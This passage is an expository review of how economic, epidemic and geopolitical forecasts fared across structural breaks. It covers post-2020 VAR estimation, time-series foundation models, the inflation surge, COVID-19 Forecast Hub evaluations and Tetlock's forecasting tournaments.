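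Suppose growth has just dropped from 0% to −5%. The ordinary model forecasts −1.5% for the next quarter, because it treats most of the drop as temporary. The robust version forecasts −7.5%, which will be closer if the slump continues but badly wrong if growth starts to rise.

Neither version predicted the slump, but the robust version's forecasts recovered from it faster. Over the first five quarters of 2008 and 2009, its typical error was 0.062 in the logarithmic units that Hendry and Mizon used, about half the ordinary model's 0.122. In the calmer years before 2008, its typical error had been about 60% larger than the ordinary model's.

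The advantage held across a wider set of models. A vector autoregression of output, inflation and interest rates produced some of the worst forecasts of British growth between 2008 and 2011, but a differenced version with the same coefficients produced some of the best. The comparisons, however, used output figures published in 2011. A forecaster in 2008 had only early estimates, which statisticians later revised, so the robust methods would probably have done less well at the time.

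The robust methods didn't help forecast unemployment. British output fell by about 6% in the recession, and unemployment rose from 5.5% to 8%. Past experience suggested it would rise much further, since a 2% fall in output in 1991–92 had taken the rate from 7% to 10%. A model that predicted unemployment from output growth alone did badly. Models that used the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate, fitted to data going back to 1865, forecast unemployment well from 2009 to 2014. Growth had fallen sharply, but the Bank of England had also cut its interest rate to 0.5%, so the gap changed little.

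Unemployment had no location shift in those years, so differencing the models or correcting their intercepts only added noise. These robust methods forecast British unemployment better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when it did shift. A forecaster in late 2008 who knew a severe crisis had begun would still not have known which series needed a robust method.

### Estimating models after March 2020

The pandemic also produced data so extreme that they could ruin the models. US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change. In April it rose by another 10 points, to 14.7%.

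In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) showed how much harm a few extreme months could do to a vector autoregression (VAR). They used monthly data on American employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020, and estimated that the shocks of March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times the normal size.

Standard estimation minimizes the sum of squared errors, so a month with an error 70 times the normal size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary months. On Lenza and Primiceri's figures, those three months out of 378 would account for about 94% of the total squared error under the old coefficients. The estimated coefficients therefore change to fit those three months and fit the other three decades of data less well. When Lenza and Primiceri included the months without adjustment, the model implied that the effects of a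 rise in unemployment would grow without limit.

To fix this, they estimated how much larger than normal the shocks had been in each of the three months and gave the months with larger shocks less weight. They also had to specify how quickly the shocks would return to normal size. With no later data, they assumed that the excess over normal would shrink by about 20% a month. Shocks that were 20 times the normal size in May would then be about five times the normal size in December 2020.

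Deleting the three months gave almost the same coefficients but made the forecast ranges much too narrow, because the model then treated the rest of 2020 as an ordinary year. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that deletion "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They changed this to "may underestimate" in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022).

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler repair. They took a model of eleven American series that they had built years earlier, estimated it only on data through January 2020, and posted new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Pandemic data did not affect the coefficients, but each forecast still started from the latest figures.

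At the end of April, the model forecast that output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. Output actually fell by 9.4%, and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The model's latest output and employment data were from March, before most of the damage. Economists in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters came much closer on output, but they had one or two more weeks and could read about the stay-at-home orders.

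A month later, the model made the opposite mistake. In its historical data, large economic shocks had lasted for years, so once it had the April data, it forecast that output would stay 15 to 20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021 and that unemployment would stay above 13%. Instead, output regained its old level and unemployment fell below 6%. Including the pandemic months in the estimation made the forecast even worse. The central forecast then put output more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2020. The collapse in output was mostly temporary, and the survey forecasters had good reason to expect this because governments had ordered businesses to close and could let them reopen.

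From July 2020 the unaltered model forecast about as well as the survey, and better for output. The July survey put output 3 to 5% below the model's path, which was more accurate. By then the data included part of the rebound, so the model could forecast without information about lockdowns. Schorfheide and Song recommend deleting the data for March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that. They compared only 17 sets of forecasts and six surveys, all from one episode, and judged the results from plots without calculating average errors.

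Schorfheide and Song also tried Lenza and Primiceri's method on forecasts made in 2021. The central forecasts were similar, but the ranges were far wider, and they considered these ranges unreasonable given what happened to output. But one fairly calm year can't show that wide ranges were a mistake, because nobody knew at the time whether more waves and lockdowns would follow. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* offers a compromise that uses the data to set how heavily to discount the extreme months. In an example with real data, the best setting ignored most, but not all, of the information from those months.

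### Pretrained models and the risk of leaked answers

Developers have recently begun to train large neural networks on huge collections of time series from many fields. These "foundation models" can forecast a new series without further fitting, so a few extreme months can't distort their coefficients. They might also have learned from other series how sudden shifts tend to unfold.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three families of time series foundation models, Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT, on New Zealand's output from 1999 to 2024. Each model received the growth figures up to a given quarter and forecast year-on-year growth for the next quarter.

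From 2017 to 2019, the average error for national output was 0.15 percentage points for the largest Moirai model and 0.41 for TimeGPT. From 2020 to 2022, the errors rose to 2.54 and 5.57 points, compared with 6.42 for the no-change forecast. Pretraining therefore didn't prevent the models' errors from growing more than tenfold during the pandemic. Moirai's error was still much smaller than that of the no-change forecast, but with only 12 quarters to compare, the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also report that the models tended to overshoot just after the shock, before their errors returned to normal.

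The researchers acknowledge that the New Zealand series may have been in the models' training data, in which case the models had been trained on the outcomes they were forecasting. Moirai's results in calm years give some reason to suspect this. Between 2009 and 2019, its typical error for quarterly growth was 0.27 points, against 0.49 and 0.63 for two models at New Zealand's central bank, even though the central bank's models used hundreds of economic indicators and Moirai used only past output.

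Some of Moirai's advantage during the pandemic could still be genuine. Year-on-year growth jumps a year after a collapse because the comparison is with a very bad quarter. A model that uses the previous four quarters can predict that jump, unlike a no-change forecast. But New Zealand's output figures for 2019 gave no sign of a lockdown, so a forecast based only on those figures could not have predicted the initial collapse. A fair test would use only outcomes from after the models' training ended.

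### The inflation surge

In May 2021, 36 private forecasters gave a median forecast of 2.3% for that year's core inflation in the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *US inflation hits 39-year high*. Core inflation excludes volatile food and energy prices. As a group, the forecasters put the chance of core inflation above 4% at 0.5%, but it turned out to be about 4.5%. None of the Federal Reserve's 18 policymakers had expected more than 2.5%, and bond prices implied much the same. Schorfheide and Song's model, whose output forecasts had recovered so well, also missed the rise. Its late-2020 forecasts kept inflation near 2% throughout 2021.

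The probability reflects worse on the forecasters than the point forecast does. An event with a true chance of 0.5% happens on average once in 200 tries, so either the forecasters were very unlucky or their ranges were far too narrow. Inflation had been low and stable for decades, and a range based on those decades would have implied that 4% was very unlikely.

Inflation forecasts missed in many countries. *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong?* (Rahbari, 2024) cites IMF figures showing that forecast errors were 2.5 times larger than usual for 2021 and five times larger for 2022. Rahbari, a former head of global macroeconomics at Citigroup, doesn't think forecasters have clearly become worse, because errors grow when inflation itself moves more.

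Errors in inflation forecasts began to grow before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the war can't be their only cause. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, studied the IMF's own core inflation forecasts from early 2021 to mid-2022. They argue that the pandemic and the recovery from it, strongly supported by government spending, started the surge, and that the war made it worse by disrupting commodity supplies. Demand recovered remarkably strongly, while markets for goods and labour behaved differently than before. Core inflation usually moves slowly, so large errors in forecasting it suggest that forecasters misjudged the balance between demand and supply, not only oil or food prices.

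In a longer working paper, *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023), Koch and Noureldin also find that the IMF's inflation forecasts were biased, that the bias grew before it subsided, and that the IMF revised its forecasts too little in response to new information. An and colleagues found the same slow adjustment in growth forecasts for earlier years.

In 2023, after two years of expecting inflation to return to normal too soon, the Federal Reserve's policymakers overestimated how long it would stay high. In June, their median forecast for core inflation at the end of the year was 3.9%, and their forecasts ranged from 3.6% to 4.5%, according to Rahbari's column as printed in Addis Fortune. The actual figure was 3.2%, below even the lowest forecast.

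British inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his report, published in April 2024, Bernanke concluded that the Bank's forecasts had become markedly less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. He criticized the Bank's outdated software and serious weaknesses in its main model. Better tools might have reduced the errors, but forecasters with different tools had made similar ones. Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around a central forecast, and to publish alternative scenarios showing what would happen if one of its main assumptions was wrong.

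## Epidemic forecasts during COVID-19

COVID-19 left a better forecasting record than the archives of economic forecasts, which cover many countries but only a few distinct crises and contain mostly single-number forecasts. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. By May 2022, the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

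All the teams answered the same questions in the same format before anyone knew the outcomes, and the archive kept the bad forecasts along with the good ones. The epidemic changed direction several times in most states, so forecasters faced far more turning points than economists do in a decade, although many states turned at about the same time. The hub opened after the virus had spread across the United States, so researchers can use its archive to study how forecasters coped with later changes, but not whether anyone foresaw the pandemic.

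Many of those changes affected the effective reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. Infections grow when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. A lockdown or a new variant can move *R* to a new level, which causes a location shift in the growth rate of infections. Some of these shifts lasted only a few months, but most of the forecasts extended just four weeks ahead, so the shifts were effectively permanent over the forecast period. A wave can also peak and decline without a structural break, because people who have recovered are harder to infect.

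### Deaths and cases

For each place and week, teams gave up to 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. These make a central estimate and 11 ranges. Researchers usually judge such forecasts by the weighted interval score, in which each range adds its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. If a team's 50% range is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the range adds 20 for its width and 40 for the miss (four times the distance of 10). The final score is a weighted average of the scores for all the ranges and the error of the central estimate. As with the Brier score, lower is better and honest forecasts do best on average.

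*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models that forecast weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The baseline forecast no change, with ranges based on the size of past weekly changes. Eighteen models beat it, including the hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions. The ensemble averaged them at first, and from July 2020 took the median at each quantile. Its error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time.

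The best single model was almost as good as the ensemble, with 37% less error than the baseline, while the worst had more than three times the baseline's error. Nobody could have known at the start which models would do well, so much of the ensemble's value was that it protected against choosing a bad one. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

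Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they had not allowed enough for a new rise in deaths. The no-change forecast got worse even faster as the horizon grew. Only 11 models beat it at one week, but 19 beat it at four weeks, so the models were more useful at the longer horizon even though their forecasts were less accurate.

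Forecasts of cases were much worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the no-change forecast for states, and 11 did so for the country. Almost all the models were overconfident. One model's 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it made no forecasts during some of the hardest weeks.

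The same gap appeared in Europe, where a similar hub collected forecasts for 32 countries. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) scored a year of these forecasts, starting in March 2021, in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. One week ahead, the European ensemble typically had 38% less error than the no-change forecast for cases and 31% less for deaths. At four weeks, the advantage shrank to 10% for cases but was still 24% for deaths.

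Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks. Many of the people who will die in the next two weeks have already tested positive, so forecasters have time to adjust when cases start to rise or fall. The delay also varies from person to person, so a sharp spike in infections produces a more gradual rise in deaths. Case forecasters have no such early signal. An infected person typically passes the virus on within a week, so a four-week case forecast depends on several rounds of infection that haven't happened yet.

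### When the waves turned

Averages obscure the weeks when forecasts were least accurate. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at four waves and found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In others, the ranges contained nearly all the outcomes, but only because they were very wide.

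The 95% ranges for case forecasts contained the actual count less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set it published, as Omicron cases began to rise rapidly, the ensemble's error was the highest on record, and case counts in most places fell outside its 95% ranges even one week ahead.

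Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts got the direction right. They sorted weeks by whether the local epidemic was growing, peaking, shrinking or at a low point. Teams predicted an increase with confidence most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, when the growth they had noticed was already ending. *The Quixotic Task of Forecasting Peaks of COVID-19* reports a more extreme case, in which an epidemic model missed a peak even though researchers had fitted it to data ending only five days earlier.

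An example shows why turning points cause such large errors. Suppose a country reports 10,000 cases this week after several weeks of 40% growth, and a new restriction then makes cases fall by 20% a week. Four weeks later, there will be about 4,100 weekly cases. Trend extrapolation predicts 38,400, more than nine times the actual number, while the no-change forecast of 10,000 is too high by a factor of 2.4. If growth had continued, trend extrapolation would have been exactly right and the no-change forecast too low by a factor of 3.8. Trend extrapolation is the more accurate method in more weeks of a long wave, but its error at a single turning point can cancel that advantage.

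The record of published case models fits this. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of them did worse than assuming no change, while only one-third did worse than continuing a linear trend. Unlike the hub evaluations, it found no advantage for ensembles, probably because it scored only the percentage error of the central estimates. Much of an ensemble's benefit comes from its wider ranges, which better reflect the uncertainty. Wide ranges also helped the no-change forecast. Lopez and colleagues found that it beat most teams during rises and falls, when its central estimate was sure to be wrong, only because its ranges were wide enough to allow for the error.

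Past accuracy was a poor guide to which model to trust next. In the European data, giving more weight to models with better records made little difference to a median ensemble. Using a median instead of an average mattered far more. For deaths one week ahead, the median had 39% less error than the no-change forecast, while a simple average had 81% more because a few extreme submissions skewed it.

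### What kept changing

Policy and behaviour were the most obvious sources of change. The US hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible development, including new restrictions, but most teams assumed that conditions would stay roughly the same. Of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, three assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period.

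Germany and Poland provide a rough comparison between unstable and stable conditions. Both governments were tightening restrictions in autumn 2020. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covered 13 teams in those months, focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because changing restrictions affected these less. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that many models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead from January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Even then, the models struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the more contagious Alpha variant took over.

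A new variant is hard to forecast from total case counts because the total can keep falling while the variant spreads. If the old variant is shrinking and still causes most infections, total cases start to rise only once the new variant is common enough. Genetic sequencing can reveal the new variant's growth earlier. But Sherratt and colleagues found that models differed widely in how well they could account for new variants, which made the ensemble very uncertain when those variants were spreading.

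Changes in reporting also made forecasts less accurate. Germany tightened its criteria for testing on 11 November 2020. States sometimes published a backlog of deaths in a single week, which caused errors in any forecast that repeated the latest figure. But such problems can't explain most of the failures. When Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised or outlying case counts, their results barely changed.

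Finally, a forecast can alter what it predicts if, for example, people stay at home after reading that hospitals will soon be full. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback but could not measure it, since nobody knows what would have happened if the CDC had published nothing. It probably affected the dramatic long-range forecasts of March 2020 more than one-week forecasts of deaths, because most people who died within a week of a forecast were already infected when it was made.

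### People compared with models

The economists who outperformed a statistical model in spring 2020 had been able to read about lockdowns before the effects showed up in the data. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, tested whether this kind of knowledge helped people forecast epidemics. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers used a web application to give a central estimate and a range for cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast.

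They compared the crowd with an ensemble of the other teams' models and with two models of their own, which they ran with little adjustment. The renewal model estimated *R* from recent data and held it constant, so its forecasts continued the latest exponential trend. The convolution model predicted deaths from reported cases, using the usual delay between report and death and the share of cases that end in death.

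The table shows each method's error two weeks ahead, divided by that of the ensemble.

| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

Every method failed to predict the November 2020 peak in German cases, and the renewal model overshot the most. The crowd adapted fastest after the peak, and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the volunteers in the crowd may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the new testing rules. The models did better at forecasting deaths, which mostly required working out the consequences of cases already reported.

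The crowd was also severely overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained 55% of case outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Both the crowd and the ensemble were small. Thirty-two people took part, but most did so only once, and a typical forecast combined six people's answers. The only two people who submitted every week were study authors. The ensemble had five models on average.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a British follow-up from May to August 2021, a crowd did about as well as the European hub's ensemble on cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews these two studies and an earlier one on influenza, and concludes that people tended to predict cases better than models did. Three studies with small crowds are limited evidence, but the pattern makes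 sense if people's main advantage is hearing news that the models don't use.

### Experts and the public in April 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) covers an earlier period than these comparisons, the first weeks of the pandemic, when data were scarcest. The researchers surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, whom the researchers recruited through social media. Everyone answered four questions about the end of the year, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

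| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

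The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are estimates based on work by a team at Imperial College London. The death count is more certain, and the experts' median forecast for it was too low by a factor of 2.5. If the experts' ranges had been well calibrated, about 75% of the ranges would have contained each outcome.

The public did worse on every question, as did the quarter of them who scored highest on a numeracy test. This subgroup's median estimate for deaths was 25,000, and their ranges contained the outcome 16% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect knowledge of published figures more than skill at prediction. An expert who had read early estimates of the fatality rate could repeat them, which would explain why the two groups differed so much on the last two questions.

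Specialists did not do reliably better at short range. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how American researchers had been surveying infectious-disease modellers since mid-February 2020, before any large modelling effort was public in the United States. On 16 and 17 March, 18 of these modellers forecast how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. Recchia and colleagues report that the modellers' combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061. Yet their range for deaths by the end of 2020, which extended to 1.2 million, contained the eventual figure of about 380,000. They allowed for more uncertainty in the year-end forecast than in the two-week one, although reported cases were already growing fast enough to make a two-week forecast very uncertain.

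### Had forecasting failed?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (June 2020), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians, Cripps and Tanner, listed predictions that had frightened governments and then proved far too high. Officials in New York had warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April, when intensive-care use first began to fall, 18,569 patients were in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital had predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but there were 896.

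They blamed poor data, hidden methods, groupthink, and models in which everyone mixes equally with everyone else. Small errors in a growth rate also compound into large errors in a total. They suspected selective reporting too, because extreme forecasts may be more likely to attract attention. If so, the forecasts people remember from spring 2020 are a biased sample of those modellers made.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that much of the evidence of failure came from one model, built at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which he thought unrepresentative of serious work. He added that critics elsewhere had treated the upper ends of ranges from past epidemics as predictions and complained that they were too high, although the upper end of a range nearly always exceeds the outcome.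 He also pointed out that Ioannidis had estimated in April that the United States would have fewer than 40,000 deaths that season. Gelman, who had worked with some of the Imperial College modellers, conceded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later in June, Ioannidis and colleagues admitted in a longer version of their paper that forecasts by one of them had failed.

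The later hub evaluations support part of each argument. Pooled forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead were clearly better than assuming no change, so the title of Ioannidis and colleagues' paper is an overstatement. Their complaint about overstated certainty is well supported. For example, the IHME's later model had 21% less error than the no-change forecast in Cramer and colleagues' comparison, but its 95% ranges contained only 59% of outcomes. Most answers about British deaths in the expert survey were far too low, which does not fit the charge that forecasters exaggerate.

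Modellers also objected that many of the supposed failures were not forecasts. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, including how governments and the public will respond, whereas a scenario, sometimes called a projection, is an estimate of what would happen under given assumptions. The best-known figure of March 2020, Imperial College's 510,000 British deaths, was a scenario in which nobody acted to slow the virus. Britain went into lockdown that month, so the actual number of deaths can't show whether the figure was right.

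Ioannidis and colleagues were wary of this defence. They argued that there was little evidence that lockdowns could prevent most deaths, and warned against crediting the measures with the whole gap between projected and actual outcomes. Their caution was reasonable, because a modeller can excuse almost any scenario by saying that its conditions were not met. The Georgia projection is harder to excuse, because the state did reopen. Defenders of the projection would have to say that people remained cautious on their own, but that would mean the modellers were wrong to assume that behaviour would follow the official rules.

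A scenario is testable only if its makers state the conditions precisely enough for others to check them. The US Scenario Modeling Hub opened in December 2020 to produce longer-term projections. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* reports that an evaluation of the hub considered both how plausible the scenarios were and how well calibrated the models were.

Forecasts are easier to score, but Bosse and colleagues warn that they can mislead policymakers. A minister deciding whether to close restaurants needs to know what will happen if they stay open. If a forecaster assumes the minister will probably close them and so predicts that cases will fall, the minister may read the forecast and decide that closing them is unnecessary.

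## Forecasting tournaments: experts, superforecasters and AI systems

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of the same events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The questions usually cover unrelated subjects, so nobody can do well for long through luck or knowledge of a single field. Tournaments provide the best evidence that some people forecast better than others. They provide much less evidence about structural breaks, because organizers prefer events that will be settled soon and seem neither certain nor far-fetched.

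### Political experts at the end of the Cold War

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts in the late 1980s and the 1990s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The Soviet Union collapsed during this period, so some were forecasting across one of the century's largest political breaks. The experts gave probabilities for events one, three and five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock compared their scores with those of simple rules, such as assuming that events would keep happening as often as before.

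Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recount in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts struggled to beat people from other fields on questions in their own. The experts also had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But they did better than chance, contrary to the popular summary that they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

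Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that depended on the region, the historical moment and the outcome being forecast. A structural break that made only some forecasts less accurate would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences in predictability.

Tetlock also compared two styles of thinking, using names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big theory, while "foxes" combine several ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast more accurately on average, but the people who foresee a particular break may still be hedgehogs. For example, a hedgehog who believed that communist economies were bound to fail might have given the Soviet collapse a higher chance than any fox did, but made other predictions from the same theory that were wrong enough to outweigh that success.

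### The search for superforecasters

From 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid for tournaments to find out how analysts could give better probabilities. Research teams competed on more than 400 questions over four years, and Tetlock's team won. Its Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals', according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) in *False Dichotomy Alert*. The rivals included an official control group and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could draw on classified information.

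The team trained its forecasters, selected the most accurate as superforecasters, and used algorithms to combine people's answers. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting superforecasters produced a larger gain (25% to 40%) than training did (8% to 12%).

IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. One question was about whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would collapse in 2013. Others were about the gap between German and Spanish bond yields and the number of casualties in naval clashes in the South or East China Sea. The questions also had to resolve soon, so that forecasters could learn from their scores.

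These rules are sensible for measuring skill, but they tend to exclude questions about structural breaks, which often look improbable beforehand. For example, a question writer who shared private forecasters' view of American inflation in May 2021 would have rejected a question about whether core inflation would exceed 4% that year.

Short deadlines also favour people who expect nothing to happen. Assad's government fell in December 2024. If a tournament had asked every year from 2013 to 2024 whether it would collapse that year, someone who always said 0% would have been right 11 times out of 12. Like a forecaster who never predicts a recession, that person would have scored only slightly worse than someone who knew the actual frequency and said one in 12 every year.

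### Forecasts over 25 years

Longer horizons give breaks more time to occur. Alongside his main study, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022, when Tetlock and colleagues scored them.

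The table shows the Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every case a probability equal to the frequency of change in the third column, which nobody could have known in advance. A forecaster who always said 0% would have had a score equal to that frequency.

| Subject | Horizon | Cases with a change | Base-rate rule | Experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
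| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At the longer horizons, experts were clearly better than both simple rules and the other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired them within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Experts gave an average chance of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave them 41%.

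In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same team discusses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation. In his account, building a bomb takes known technology and a government that wants one, and an expert can check for both. But borders change for many local reasons, and few people know the politics of both Sudan and Kosovo.

The commentary also suggests that the better nuclear forecasters were foxes. The non-experts gave Taiwan (7% against 1%) and Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%) higher chances than the experts did. A forecaster who relied only on the theory that threatened countries arm themselves would make that mistake, while one who also considered sanctions and domestic politics might avoid it. The suggestion is an inference from the pattern of answers, because the researchers had not measured the forecasters' styles of thinking.

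The evidence for long-range skill is thin. All the successful nuclear predictions concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were 0%, partly because the scale had no options between 0% and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that the questions contain a structural break. For nuclear proliferation, a break would be a lasting change in how often countries acquire nuclear weapons, not one country's first test, however momentous for that country. The end of the Cold War was such a break for borders, as the Soviet Union alone became 15 countries. Tetlock asked about borders only in 1997, when most of those changes had already happened. His 1988 list of possible nuclear powers left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which became independent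 three years later with Soviet warheads on their territory. Hardly anyone would have thought to include them, because they were not yet countries in 1988.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts had the better Brier score for these two forecasts, at 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. Such a reversal must happen whenever the best forecasters think a disaster less likely than other people do and the disaster then occurs.

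### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of researchers, ran two tournaments after a shock had already begun and reported them in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast each month of the year ahead. They could choose from 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. The organizers gave them data from January 2017 to March 2020. In November 2020, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months, with data up to September.

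The Collaborative compared the teams with three simple methods: the historical average, a linear trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. The scientists were significantly better than all three on one of the 12 measures in May and five in November. Beating all three is a strict standard, because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best. The scientists did better than the average of the three methods on three measures in May and seven in November. In the first tournament, they also beat a sample of 802 members of the public, but on only four of the 12 measures.

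Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, but the Collaborative found that they shrank. It measured errors as a multiple of the monthly error that a no-change forecast had made before the pandemic. For forecasts made in May 2020, this multiple averaged 3.2 over the first six months and 2.6 over the next six. Many of the measures moved sharply early in the pandemic and then began to return to normal. The teams had started from the latest pre-pandemic figures, so their forecasts became more accurate as this happened. For those measures, the pandemic looks more like a temporary shock than a structural break.

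Teams that took part in both tournaments had an average error of 2.5 when they forecast the winter of 2020–21 in May, and 2.0 when they forecast the same months in the autumn. Teams that joined in November did just as well as those that had revised their earlier forecasts, so the improvement probably came from the new data rather than practice.

One measure, bias against African Americans, may have had a real location shift. In May, the teams predicted more bias than the later surveys found. In November, this became one of the areas where they beat all three simple methods. The Collaborative suggests that the killing of George Floyd, just after the first tournament began, changed attitudes, but calls this explanation speculative. If it is right, the teams missed the break and adapted once it showed up in their data.

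About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and they did worse than teams that used past data. Simple statistical models also beat complex ones. Teams that built the course of the pandemic into their forecasts were not significantly more accurate, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

### How many questions contained a break?

Tetlock and colleagues do not report how many of the 400-odd questions in the intelligence tournaments involved a structural break. Counting them would be difficult, because it often takes years after a question closes to tell whether a change has lasted. The way IARPA chose its questions suggests that there were few.

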